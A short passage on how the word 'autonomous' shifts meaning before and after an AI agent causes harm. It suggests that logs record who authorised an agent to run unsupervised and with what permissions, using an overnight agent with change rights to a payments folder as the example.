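Whether the word "autonomous" helps depends partly on when people use it. Before a machine starts work, calling it autonomous is a reason to add safeguards, but after it has done harm, the same description can sound like an excuse. A team could avoid this by recording who left the machine unsupervised, as well as that it was unsupervised. Instead of "the agent worked autonomously from seven until three", the team could write "the agent worked unsupervised from seven until three, with permission from the head of engineering to change anything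 in the payments folder".
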